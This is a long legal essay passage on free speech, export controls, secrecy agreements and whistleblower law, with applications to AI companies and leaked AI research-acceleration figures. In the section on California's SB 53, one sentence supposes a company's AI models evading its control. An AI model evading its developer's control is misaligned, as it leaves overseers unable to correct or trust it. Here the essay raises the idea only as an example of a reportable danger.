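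The government did not seriously dispute that cryptographers communicate in source code, but argued that it regulated only what the code could make a computer do. Fletcher answered that source code cannot run a computer until someone compiles it. More importantly, she thought that under the government's argument, "one drop of 'direct functionality'" would cancel the protection of any speech. She predicted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said that this should not let officials require a license to talk. People now direct AI models in ordinary English, so her prediction has largely come true, and the government's argument would cover more speech today than it did in 1999.

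The panel then measured the Commerce Department's procedure against the Freedman safeguards, the Supreme Court's requirements for a speech-licensing scheme. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, so a referral could delay an answer indefinitely. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department, which only had to answer "within a reasonable time," and no court could review the final decision. The scheme failed because it lacked both a short, fixed deadline and prompt court review, so Fletcher did not need to decide whether the government also had to start the court case and carry the burden of proof, a safeguard on which Supreme Court justices had disagreed.

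Her opinion left several large questions open. The government never argued that publishing Snuffle would meet the Stewart test of sure, direct and immediate damage, so the panel did not weigh any harm to national security. A case in which the government did claim such harm would be different. The panel also did not decide whether the rules were content-based. All three judges, including the dissenter, thought the government's purpose did not affect whether a license requirement was a prior restraint.

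The purpose of a licensing scheme has mattered more since *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for rallies in a park. The Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit scheme does not need the Freedman safeguards, although it must still give officials adequate standards and allow effective court review. Fletcher's objections to unlimited discretion and the lack of court review would survive that ruling. Her objection to the missing deadlines might not, if the government persuaded a court that controls on code are content-neutral.

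She also expressed "no opinion" on object code. Snuffle did not include any, and neither side had offered evidence that cryptographers communicate in it. But Patel's order covered all encryption software, and the panel upheld it in full because it could not remove source code from the regulations without rewriting them line by line. The ruling would thus have let Bernstein publish object code, though no appellate judge had held that object code was speech.

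### What the dissent got right

Judge Thomas Nelson thought the majority had misjudged the purpose of source code, which he called a building tool. Engineers write in C because writing ones and zeros would take far too long, and a few keystrokes turn the result into a working encryption machine. In his view, most people who obtain such code want to protect their messages, have no interest in discussing how the code works, and couldn't read it. He therefore considered exporting source code to be conduct, like exporting encryption hardware, which the rules also covered.

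Nelson agreed that Bernstein used code to express scientific ideas, but he thought a law aimed mostly at conduct should not be struck down entirely just because some people occasionally break it by speaking. He would have sent the case back so that Bernstein could argue that the rules were invalid as applied to him. Bernstein would have had a strong case, because the Snuffle code left out the hash function and could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

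Nelson was probably right about most users, but the record did not help him. Bernstein's side had filed extensive evidence that programmers communicate in code, and the government had filed nothing to rebut it. The government had said that it would control encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does," whatever ideas the software reflected. Nelson's approach would also have been slow for researchers, who would have had to litigate one program at a time.

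The decision was closer than the two-to-one vote implies. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but wrote that he recognized "the validity of Judge Nelson's view" about the code's function, and he suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

### How the case ended

The government asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug announced in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* that a majority of the active judges had voted to rehear the case and that the three-judge panel's opinion was withdrawn. The larger panel never heard the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for anyone who published their own source code, provided they emailed the government the web address, or sent a copy, by the time of posting. On April 11 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel.

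In January 2002 Bernstein filed a new complaint, objecting among other things that researchers had to notify the government of code they posted online but not of code on paper. He also argued that the rules could prevent him from collaborating at scientific conferences, because he might not find a telephone line for his laptop to send the notice. In its *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2002), the Department of Justice called this argument "detached from the regulations." It said that the rules did not cover open conferences, academic discussion or private email about cryptography, and that none of the four programs officials had been able to examine required an encryption license.

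At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer said that it would not use the rules to prosecute cryptographers doing legitimate research (McCullagh 2003, *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*). With that assurance, Patel dismissed the case in 2003, leaving Bernstein free to return if the government seriously threatened to enforce the rules. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* dates the dismissal to July 8 and attributes it to lack of standing, while McCullagh reported the dismissal in mid-October. Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, describes it as a ruling that his claims were not ripe.

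Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government kept changing the rules to derail his suit. The Department of Justice denied that this was the motive for the 1996 transfer, pointing out that the President had announced it three weeks before Patel ruled. Because of the rule changes, the government never had to defend its license requirement before the Supreme Court or the full Ninth Circuit.

In *Bernstein*, the appeals court withdrew its own opinion, the Commerce Department changed its rules, and the government then won in the trial court. Many accounts misstate this ending. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, correctly notes that the opinion lacks legal force but wrongly writes that the State Department "settled with Bernstein." Some papers on AI law wrongly report that the government withdrew the case.

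Others treat the opinion as if it were still law. Gold (2009), in *Thomas Jefferson, We Have a Problem*, argued that for aerospace companies, *Bernstein* "clearly demonstrates the unconstitutional nature of the ITAR," the arms-export rules, though the court had withdrawn the opinion ten years earlier. Bernstein's own lawyers cited it in 2002, and the Department of Justice objected that it "no longer exists."

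The panel's opinion therefore binds no court, including the Ninth Circuit. Lawyers can quote its reasoning as the view of two judges. Patel's 1996 and 1997 rulings are a trial judge's decisions, which other judges need not follow, about rules the government has since replaced. No appellate opinion still in force holds that licensing encryption software is an unconstitutional prior restraint. For companies in California, where most of the large American AI developers are based, the binding Ninth Circuit precedent is *Edler Industries*, the 1978 decision that upheld arms-export licensing rules after reading them narrowly.

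### Junger v. Daley

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department about material he wanted to put on his website, and officials told him that four of five programs needed licenses. They cleared the printed first chapter of his textbook but said an electronic copy that included the encryption code would need a license.

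A federal trial judge in Ohio, James Gwin, ruled against Junger in 1998. Gwin thought that in the overwhelming majority of cases people exported encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas." Nelson quoted him at length in the *Bernstein* dissent a year later.

In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court said the code's function still matters in judging how strong the government's reason for regulating it is. It chose intermediate scrutiny, the same test Richey had used in *Karn*, but described it more strictly. The government would have to show, with more than an official's prediction, that the harms it feared were real and that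 its rule would directly and materially reduce them.

The court did not apply the test itself. Commerce had changed its rules three months earlier, so the judges sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new version. They noted that the record did not settle whether national security outweighed the free exchange of encryption code. *Junger* is good authority that source code is speech and that intermediate scrutiny applies to controls on its function. It does not establish whether any particular control is valid, and the court did not discuss whether a license requirement is a prior restraint.

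The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected, in a passage that Rozenshtein reprints, that the court's reason for protecting code would protect everything. *Junger* called source code an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming. By that logic, Kerr argued, a padlock is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about padlocks, since a person learns most about one by taking it apart, and robbing a bank is an expressive way to teach bank robbery. His objection works against the sentence in *Junger* but less well against Fletcher's reasoning, which depended on evidence that people in a particular field regularly write code for one another to read. Locksmiths do not ordinarily make padlocks to communicate with one another.

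### Code that acts without a reader's judgment

In two decisions, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, asked instead whether a person has to think about the message before it takes effect.

*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned Recurrence, a program that told customers when to buy and sell contracts on the Swiss franc. Its sellers advertised large profits to people who followed every signal without second-guessing it. The regulator charged the sellers with fraud and with giving trading advice without registering. They replied that the registration requirement was an unconstitutional license to speak. The court disagreed, because customers who used the program as advertised acted on its messages mechanically, without weighing them. The words "buy" and "sell" therefore worked like a command that starts a machine, even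 though a person carried them out. The ruling depended on how the sellers had marketed the program, and a newsletter that explained the same trading method for readers to consider would have been ordinary speech.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption film studios use to prevent DVD copying. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and others wrote it in 1999. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program on the magazine's website with an article about it. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in such tools, and a judge ordered Corley to take the program down and stop linking to other sites that carried it.

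The Second Circuit agreed with Corley that computer code can be speech, even if few people understand it. The court said a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same constitutional protection as a novel in English. It also read *Vartuli* narrowly, reasoning that code does not lose its protection merely because it can also run, since a programmer who reads a program can learn from it and judge it.

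The court still ruled against Corley, applying intermediate scrutiny and upholding the order. Congress had banned DeCSS for what the program does, and would have banned it even if it expressed nothing. The court compared the program to a skeleton key and stressed that anyone could use it to copy a film with a few clicks and that the internet could spread it worldwide at once. It admitted that it had to choose between tolerating some loss of communication and tolerating some illegal decryption.

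In Corley's case, the studios had to sue under a specific act of Congress, and a judge held a trial before issuing a permanent injunction. No licensing office was involved. A government that required a permit to post code could cite *Corley* to argue that code's function justifies regulation, but it would still have to answer Fletcher's objections to licensing.

### Prose, source code and machine instructions

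Together, these cases give the most protection to prose about a method. The State Department allowed Schneier's book to be exported and eventually cleared Bernstein's paper. Fletcher placed Bernstein's English instructions nearer "the heartland of the First Amendment" than the programs they described. Officials suppress a written explanation because of what readers will learn from it, so their order is content-based and needs the strongest kind of justification. The main precedent for such an order, the *Progressive* injunction, is weak.

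Source code also counts as speech, but the government may restrict it for what it does when run if the restriction passes intermediate scrutiny. How hard that is depends partly on whether the code works on its own and whether it has already been published. DeCSS worked immediately for anyone who downloaded it, whereas Snuffle needed a component it did not include, and Karn's code was already in a book on sale. If officials restrict source code because of the ideas it teaches, intermediate scrutiny is no longer the right standard, even if the code also works.

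Instructions that only a machine will use have the weakest claim to First Amendment protection. Fletcher left object code undecided, and *Vartuli* denied protection to messages that worked as mechanical triggers. Rozenshtein concludes that courts have wisely avoided repeating Patel's holding on object code, since programmers rarely study it to see how a program works. *Corley* complicates that view, because its example of a novel written in ones and zeros suggests that notation alone does not determine whether something is protected. Corley had posted DeCSS in both object code and source code, and the court did not treat the two differently.

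First Amendment coverage depends more on the recipient than on the language. The plain English words in *Vartuli* were not covered because nobody was meant to think about them, while the C programs in *Bernstein* and *Junger* were covered because colleagues read them. Most software falls between these cases, so a court has to ask who uses it and how. That question became harder when officials began to control AI model weights, which people share by the billion but can hardly read.

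### The exclusions for published work and fundamental research

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control goods, software and "technology," which they define as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. But they exclude published technology and software, and the results of fundamental research. In the Bernstein litigation, the Department of Justice called the rules "solicitous of First Amendment activities" and listed exclusions for publicly available information, teaching and academic discussion.

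Under definitions that the department rewrote in 2016, unclassified technology or software is "published" once its owner makes it available to the public without restricting who may pass it on. An owner can do this by selling it in a bookstore, putting it in a public library, presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website. Sending a manuscript or an algorithm to a foreign coauthor, editor or reviewer also counts if the author intends to make it public. The exclusion matters most to companies and people outside universities. An AI laboratory that posts a research method on its public website does not need an export license for that method, but it might need one to send the method to an engineer in Beijing without publishing it.

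That result makes sense as a rule about speech, and it matches the Office of Legal Counsel's 1981 distinction between helping a foreign customer and addressing the public. It seems backward to people who see export control as a way to keep knowledge from rivals, because publication gives the method to every rival at once.

The exclusion for fundamental research uses much the same definition as President Reagan's 1985 directive, and it requires that researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. It applies before publication, so a laboratory can discuss its work with foreign students and colleagues without a license. Because the researchers must intend to publish, a company cannot use this exclusion for methods it keeps secret. If it decides to release a method, it can rely on the exclusion for published work.

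In 1996, when officials moved encryption to the Export Administration Regulations, they denied encryption software the exclusions that other programs had for published software and fundamental research. In 2000 the Commerce Department replaced the license requirement for published source code with a notice requirement, and later that year it did the same for object code compiled from that source code. Since 2021 the notice has been required only if the encryption is nonstandard.

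The exclusions are regulations, so the department that wrote them can amend them. In 1996 it withdrew them from encryption software without a new act of Congress, and it could try to do the same for another kind of software or technology. Researchers would then have to rely on the First Amendment itself, as Bernstein did.

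## What employees and contractors agree to keep secret, from 1972 to now

Many people who know about AI research have promised secrecy, either to the government in return for access to its secrets or to an employer in return for a job. Daniel Bernstein had made no such promise to the government before he asked to publish his encryption program, and neither had Howard Morland before he wrote about the hydrogen bomb. When someone has promised the government secrecy, courts apply a test that is much easier for the government to meet than the one in the Pentagon Papers case. Promises to private employers mostly fall outside the First Amendment and are limited instead by a patchwork of whistleblower laws.

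### Marchetti's manuscript

Victor Marchetti worked at the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and rose to executive assistant to the deputy director. When he joined, he signed an agreement not to divulge classified information without written permission, and when he left he signed a secrecy oath. He then wrote a spy novel, a critical article for *The Nation* and, in March 1972, an account of his experiences that he sent to *Esquire* and six other publishers. The government said the account contained classified information. In May a trial judge ordered him to submit anything he wrote about the agency or intelligence, including fiction, thirty days before he released it to anyone.

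Marchetti relied on the Pentagon Papers case, which the Supreme Court had decided less than a year before. In *United States v. Marchetti*, Chief Judge Haynsworth (1972), writing for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the comparison because Marchetti had learned the secrets in a position of trust and had signed a contract to keep them. He could have refused to sign, and then the CIA would not have hired him or shown him anything. Haynsworth also cited a case in which the government had stopped a contractor from revealing the details of a torpedo to other customers.

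The appeals court narrowed the trial judge's order. Marchetti could publish unclassified information, and classified information that was already in the public domain. His exit oath was unenforceable where it covered unclassified information. The CIA had to respond to a submitted manuscript within thirty days. If it refused permission, the author had to go to court, although the Freedman safeguards put that burden on the censor. The judge could then decide only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public. Judge Craven concurred, but wrote that courts should also be able to reject an arbitrary classification.

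Craven had a point, because a promise to keep classified information secret covers whatever officials choose to classify. Hathaway, in *Secrecy's End*, quotes a former head of the government's classification oversight office, who thought that more than half of the information that met the criteria for classification should not be classified. She also quotes a former NSA director who once received an email marked Top Secret that said "Merry Christmas." Some later courts have examined classification decisions more closely. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington required the CIA to give judges a reasoned explanation of why it had classified the passages it cut.

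The CIA first demanded 339 deletions from the book Marchetti went on to write, and his lawyers negotiated the number down to 168, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*.

### Snepp's profits

Frank Snepp, a CIA officer in South Vietnam, signed a broader promise in 1968. He agreed not to publish "any information or material relating to the Agency" without its specific prior approval, and he made a similar commitment when he left in 1976. He led officials to believe he would submit his book about the CIA's activities in Vietnam, *Decent Interval*, for approval, then published it without doing so. For purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information.

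In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), six Supreme Court justices ruled against Snepp anyway, without hearing oral argument. They held that he had broken a trust by not letting the CIA review the manuscript, whatever it contained. The Court gave the government everything he earned from the book, for which he had already received about $60,000 in advances, and left in place an order to submit his future writing for review.

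The Court addressed the First Amendment in a single footnote. It called the agreement a "reasonable means" of protecting a vital interest, and added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees even without an agreement. This standard is much easier for the government to meet than the Stewart test, which requires it to show that damage will surely follow. The justices accepted that Snepp had a right to publish unclassified material, but he had to let the CIA review it first instead of deciding for himself that it was unclassified.

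Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, dissented. He argued that Snepp's agreement existed to protect classified information, and his book had revealed none. The CIA's director had testified that foreign sources stopped cooperating after books like Snepp's, but Stevens suggested that leaks of actual secrets might have been the cause. He also objected that neither a statute nor the contract authorized the Court to take Snepp's profits. The majority answered that a trial over damages might force the CIA to disclose the secrets it was protecting. The Cato Institute has described employment contracts as a more expedient tool against leaks than prosecution, which requires proving several difficult points about the information and its use.

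The opinion left unclear who must go to court when an author and the agency disagree about a manuscript. In a footnote, the Court wrote that if Snepp had submitted his book and the two sides had disagreed, the agency would have had to seek an injunction. But the footnote cited *Marchetti*, which had put that burden on the author.

### The challenge to the whole system

In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former employees of the military and intelligence agencies asked the courts to strike down prepublication review as a whole. Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked for the Director of National Intelligence, appealed the cuts to his history of the CIA and eventually published about 80% of what the agencies had first removed. Melvin Goodman waited eleven months for the CIA to review his ninth book. Timothy Edgar accepted cuts he thought unjustified, partly to avoid delay and partly to stay on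 good terms with the reviewers. Judges don't rule on cuts that writers accept, so court records probably understate how much reviewers remove without good reason.

The Fourth Circuit ruled for the government in *Edgar v. Haines*. Judge Niemeyer (2021) compared prepublication review to a funnel, in which authors must submit a great deal so that reviewers can remove a little. He read *Snepp* as requiring only that the system be reasonable, and thought that the plaintiffs had waived most of their objections when they signed their secrecy agreements. He accepted target dates for decisions as sufficient, although no agency bound itself to meet them. Press groups argued to the Supreme Court that *Snepp* should not govern so sprawling a system, but the Court declined to hear the case on May 23, 2022 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Edgar v. Haines*). The ruling binds federal courts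 in only five states, but two of them contain the Pentagon and the headquarters of the CIA and the NSA.

This case left unclassified material with less protection than *Marchetti* had given it. The Pentagon's rules let reviewers withhold unclassified facts that might together expose a secret, and reviewers also look for export-controlled information. The duty to submit material for review is broader than the power to withhold it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires its former staff to submit any publication that discusses "national security." If an analyst left that office for an AI company and wrote an essay arguing that research acceleration endangers the country, she would apparently have to submit it before publishing, even if she had learned everything in it at her new job.

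### What the promise does

In 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld an order restricting the speech of people who had not agreed to secrecy. The order barred the Masts, defendants in a civil case, from identifying the anonymous plaintiffs to anyone who had not signed a nondisclosure agreement. The Masts argued that this was a content-based prior restraint that could not survive strict scrutiny, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Limited gag order is not unconstitutional* (2026). The court agreed that it was a content-based prior restraint but upheld it because of national security concerns. A legal commentary reposted as Spill's *Injunction Against Publicly Identifying Pseudonymous Litigants Is Content-Based Prior Restraint* called such concerns very rare in these cases. The government can therefore sometimes restrict the speech of people who never agreed to secrecy, but it needs a much stronger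 reason.

Consent only partly explains *Marchetti* and *Snepp*. Ashley Overbey settled a police-misconduct claim against Baltimore for $63,000 and promised not to discuss it. When she answered hostile comments online, the city kept half the money. In *Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore* (2019), the Fourth Circuit held the promise unenforceable because the public's interest in hearing such complaints outweighed the city's interest in silence. The CIA had told Marchetti and Snepp many secrets, while Baltimore had told Overbey none. The best way to reconcile the cases seems to be that the government can make people promise to protect what it tells them, but has much less power to buy their silence about everything else.

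### The price of a contract or grant

The same problem arises when companies and universities take government money. The government need not fund anyone, but the rule against unconstitutional conditions generally bars it from making people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit.

The leading case on speech is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress funded groups that fought HIV/AIDS abroad on the conditions that they not use the money to promote prostitution and that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. The groups challenged only the second condition, since they worked with prostitutes and wanted to stay neutral. The Supreme Court struck it down, six to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may define what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the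 program. He admitted that the line is not always clear, because the government can describe almost any program broadly enough to include the condition. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the government may choose partners who share its goals.

An earlier case dealt more directly with research secrecy. The National Institutes of Health offered Stanford University a contract to study an artificial heart device, on condition that researchers get approval before publishing preliminary findings. Stanford refused the term. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), Harold Greene, a trial judge in Washington, held the condition unconstitutional. His ruling does not bind other courts, but it could be cited against any agency that wants to fund unclassified AI research and control the results.

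A Pentagon contract can therefore require an AI company to keep classified work secret. A standard clause in defense contracts also bars companies from releasing unclassified information about the contract or a related program without approval, except for fundamental research and information that is already public. In September 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed adding reporting requirements. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), their bill would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. These companies would have to report thefts and sabotage of their models, and notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of any "development" that posed an acute national security risk.

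Such a duty would be easier to defend than a gag because it requires a company to tell the Pentagon about products the Pentagon is buying and leaves the company free to tell the public too. But a sudden jump in how much research a company's models lead might count as a "development" that the company must report. Under Pentagon rules, prepublication review covers anything that "relates to" information in the Pentagon's custody, and it applies to contractors who have had access to Pentagon information. Once the company had reported the jump, officials could argue that cleared staff must submit articles about it for review, even though it happened in the company's own commercial research.

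A term forbidding a contractor to publish any acceleration figures, even about research the government did not pay for, would go beyond the program. The government could reply that the program is "keeping America's lead in AI," but Roberts warned about that kind of broad description. The Supreme Court also held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for their speech, much as it protects public employees. That case involved a Kansas trash hauler who criticized the officials who hired him. Retaliation against a contractor is also at issue in *Anthropic v. Department of War*.

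### Four people who know the same number

Suppose an AI laboratory does some classified work for the Pentagon, and its commercial division finds that its models now lead half of its research. The company decides not to publish the figure, but four people who know it want to publish it.

A government employee with a clearance, who learned the figure while evaluating the laboratory's model, is bound to secrecy almost entirely by the government. She has promised on Standard Form 312 never to give classified information to unauthorized people, and her agency probably requires prepublication review. If the figure is merely confidential business information, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal it without legal authority. The First Amendment limits all these restrictions, but courts apply the reasonableness test, which weighs her interest in speaking against the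 government's interest as her employer. Federal whistleblower law gives her some help. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court protected an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to flight security, because an agency regulation, not a statute, forbade the disclosure. The employee's case would be harder because a statute forbids her disclosure.

A cleared employee of the laboratory has made promises to both the government and the company. Like government employees, cleared contractor staff sign Form 312. If their work involves intelligence sources and methods, they also sign Form 4414, which requires them to submit for review any writing that describes such work or may derive from it. *Marchetti* applies to contractors too. Danny Stillman, who had worked at Los Alamos when the University of California ran it, wrote a book about China's nuclear weapons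 program, and in 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington held that he had no First Amendment right to publish whatever the government had properly classified. But the laboratory's commercial figure is not classified, and *Marchetti* covers only classified information a person obtained through the job. The main restriction on this employee is the company's confidentiality agreement, which the First Amendment barely limits.

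His uncleared colleague has promised the government nothing. He is bound only by his private agreement with the company, any secrecy terms the company passes down from its contracts, and laws that apply to everyone, such as the export rules. If officials went to court to stop him from publishing, they could not rely on *Snepp* and would face the same heavy presumption against prior restraint that the government faced in the Pentagon Papers case. This gives him the strongest position of the four against the government. The company could still sue him for breach of contract and would have a strong case, as it would against the others at the laboratory.

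A former employee keeps whatever secrecy duties she had. Forms 312 and 4414 both apply "at all times thereafter," and a company's confidentiality agreement normally outlasts the job. Her employer can no longer fire her, but it may still control shares or severance pay she is counting on. If she gives the number to a reporter, her promises don't bind the reporter, whose case raises a separate First Amendment question.

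### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The terms also barred people from saying that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Chief executive Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision on vested shares and that the company had never taken any back. OpenAI released former employees from the non-disparagement terms. Anthropic had also used such terms in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that July that the company was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

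Non-disparagement clauses reach speech that confidentiality agreements do not. Jacob Coxon's accusation against AI companies in his September 2026 resignation post, for example, reveals no trade secret. Neither do the policy demands that surrounded that month's departures. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control* reported insiders calling for enforceable treaties and a global licensing regime for superintelligence as another researcher quit. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would hardly restrict such statements, but a clause like OpenAI's would have made them expensive. By contrast, the ordinary agreement already covers an unpublished acceleration figure.

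The First Amendment gives these employees little help because the company is a private party. A court that enforces the agreement is part of the government, but the Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that the First Amendment does not exempt anyone from ordinary contract law. Two Minnesota newspapers had promised a political source anonymity and then named him, and he lost his job. The Court agreed that enforcing the promise was government action, but reasoned that the newspapers had imposed the restriction on themselves. Four justices dissented. An AI employee who argued that courts could not enforce his confidentiality agreement would have to overcome that decision.

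### Laws that limit private gags

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover disclosures to the press, or disclosures made because an employee thinks that research is moving dangerously fast but legally.

The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to its staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule by requiring staff to get the company's consent before talking to regulators. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. When an AI company sells shares, the rule could matter a great deal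 for figures on how much AI accelerates its research. If a company told investors that its models led a quarter of its research while its internal records showed half, an employee could take the records to the commission, whatever the employee's agreement said, but could not rely on the rule to post them online.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies specifically to AI companies. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. An engineer who works on training speed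 may not be covered. Even a safety researcher would need to connect the acceleration figure to a danger, for example by showing that the company's models were evading its control and that the faster pace left no time to fix the problem.

On May 15, 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in Congress with a wider rule, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged AI workers from talking to the government. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also from his office, softened this claim to the companies' "alleged use" of such agreements and said 22 groups supported the bill.

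The bill would protect former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's boss among those who could receive a report, and says a worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. By that description, the bill would not protect a resignation post addressed to the public.

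Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November. A 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4 also includes whistleblower protections. The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Lawyers could dispute whether that phrase covers SB 53's rule about employment contracts. If it does, the federal protections would replace California's.

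Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 die and must be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies. Grassley, a Republican, will no longer control the Judiciary Committee's agenda, though the Senate sent the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, not to Judiciary.

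## National security and technical speech in the courts, 2001–2025

A reporter who receives a leaked acceleration figure has not promised the company or the government to keep it secret. Officials who wanted to punish her for publishing it would probably look first to the Espionage Act of 1917, which protects "information relating to the national defense." In a 1945 spy case, Judge Learned Hand decided how much private information that phrase covers, and lawyers still start from his answer.

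### Heine's aircraft reports

Edmund Heine was a German-born former Ford manager and a naturalized American citizen. When he returned from Europe in May 1940, Volkswagen asked him to find out what he could about the American automobile and aviation industries. He read magazines and technical catalogues, wrote to aircraft makers, and talked with factory employees and with attendants at the New York World's Fair. He condensed what he learned into reports on how many planes of each kind the industry was making and planned to make, where the factories were, and how many people worked in them. He mailed the reports to addresses in New York and Peru to be forwarded to Germany. A jury convicted him of conspiring to violate the Espionage Act and of conspiring to evade registration as a foreign agent.

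In *United States v. Heine*, Hand (1945) reversed Heine's espionage conviction, although he thought only "a simpleton" could fail to see whom Heine was working for. Hand wrote that every part of a modern economy matters in war, including crop yields and engineering schools. The Espionage Act also punished helping any foreign nation, even an ally. Read literally, it would criminalize mailing a railway map or a book on modern physics to a British subject. Hand concluded that people may send abroad whatever they may lawfully broadcast at home. Heine had sorted and condensed the facts, but this made no difference because the act was aimed at the substance of the information, not at making it easier to use.

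Heine's reports covered the output, capacity and staffing of a private industry with military importance, so they resemble acceleration figures more closely than a warhead design or a cipher does. Hand's view of compilation is also the opposite of Judge Warren's in the *Progressive* case. Warren, applying a different statute, counted Morland's skill in combining public facts against him.

Hand was interpreting a statute, so Congress could pass a broader one, and he did not say whether the First Amendment would allow it. He also relied on the fact that no official had suggested that the aircraft makers keep anything secret. He wrote that the armed services must be trusted to decide what is safe to release, and he treated their silence as consent. If the Army had asked for secrecy and a manufacturer had talked anyway, this reasoning would not clearly have protected Heine. Later courts turned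 Hand's point into a requirement that the government have "closely held" the information. That favors an AI company, since the government can't closely hold what it never had, but it also gives officials a reason to ask companies to share their figures in confidence.

### The tape in the mailbox

In 1993, during a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania school district, someone illegally recorded a cell phone call between two teachers' union leaders. One of them said that if the school board did not move, the union would have to go to the board members' homes and "blow off their front porches." A local opponent of the union found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who played it on the air. Federal law prohibited anyone from disclosing a call they knew, or had reason to know, had been illegally intercepted.

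In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the First Amendment protected Frederick Vopper, a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call. Vopper had played no part in the recording and had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call was about a matter of public concern. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "a stranger's illegal conduct" did not remove the protection, and that the normal way to deter illegal recording is to punish the person who does it.

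Stevens left open whether the law could punish the disclosure of "trade secrets or domestic gossip." Justices Breyer and O'Connor, whose votes he needed for a majority, joined his opinion but wrote separately that the ruling was narrow, stressing that the tape contained a threat of violence. A reporter with a leaked figure on the acceleration of AI development could argue that its speed concerns everyone, and the company would answer that the figure is a trade secret. The reporter's argument is fairly strong for a percentage, which is of little use to a competitor, and weaker for a training recipe.

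*Bartnicki* does not protect a person who has her own duty to stay silent. In *Boehner v. McDermott* (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against a congressman who had given reporters an illegally recorded call, because the rules of the House ethics committee, on which he sat, required him to keep the tape confidential. An AI company's employee would face a similar argument if her contract required confidentiality.

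### The Espionage Act and people outside the government

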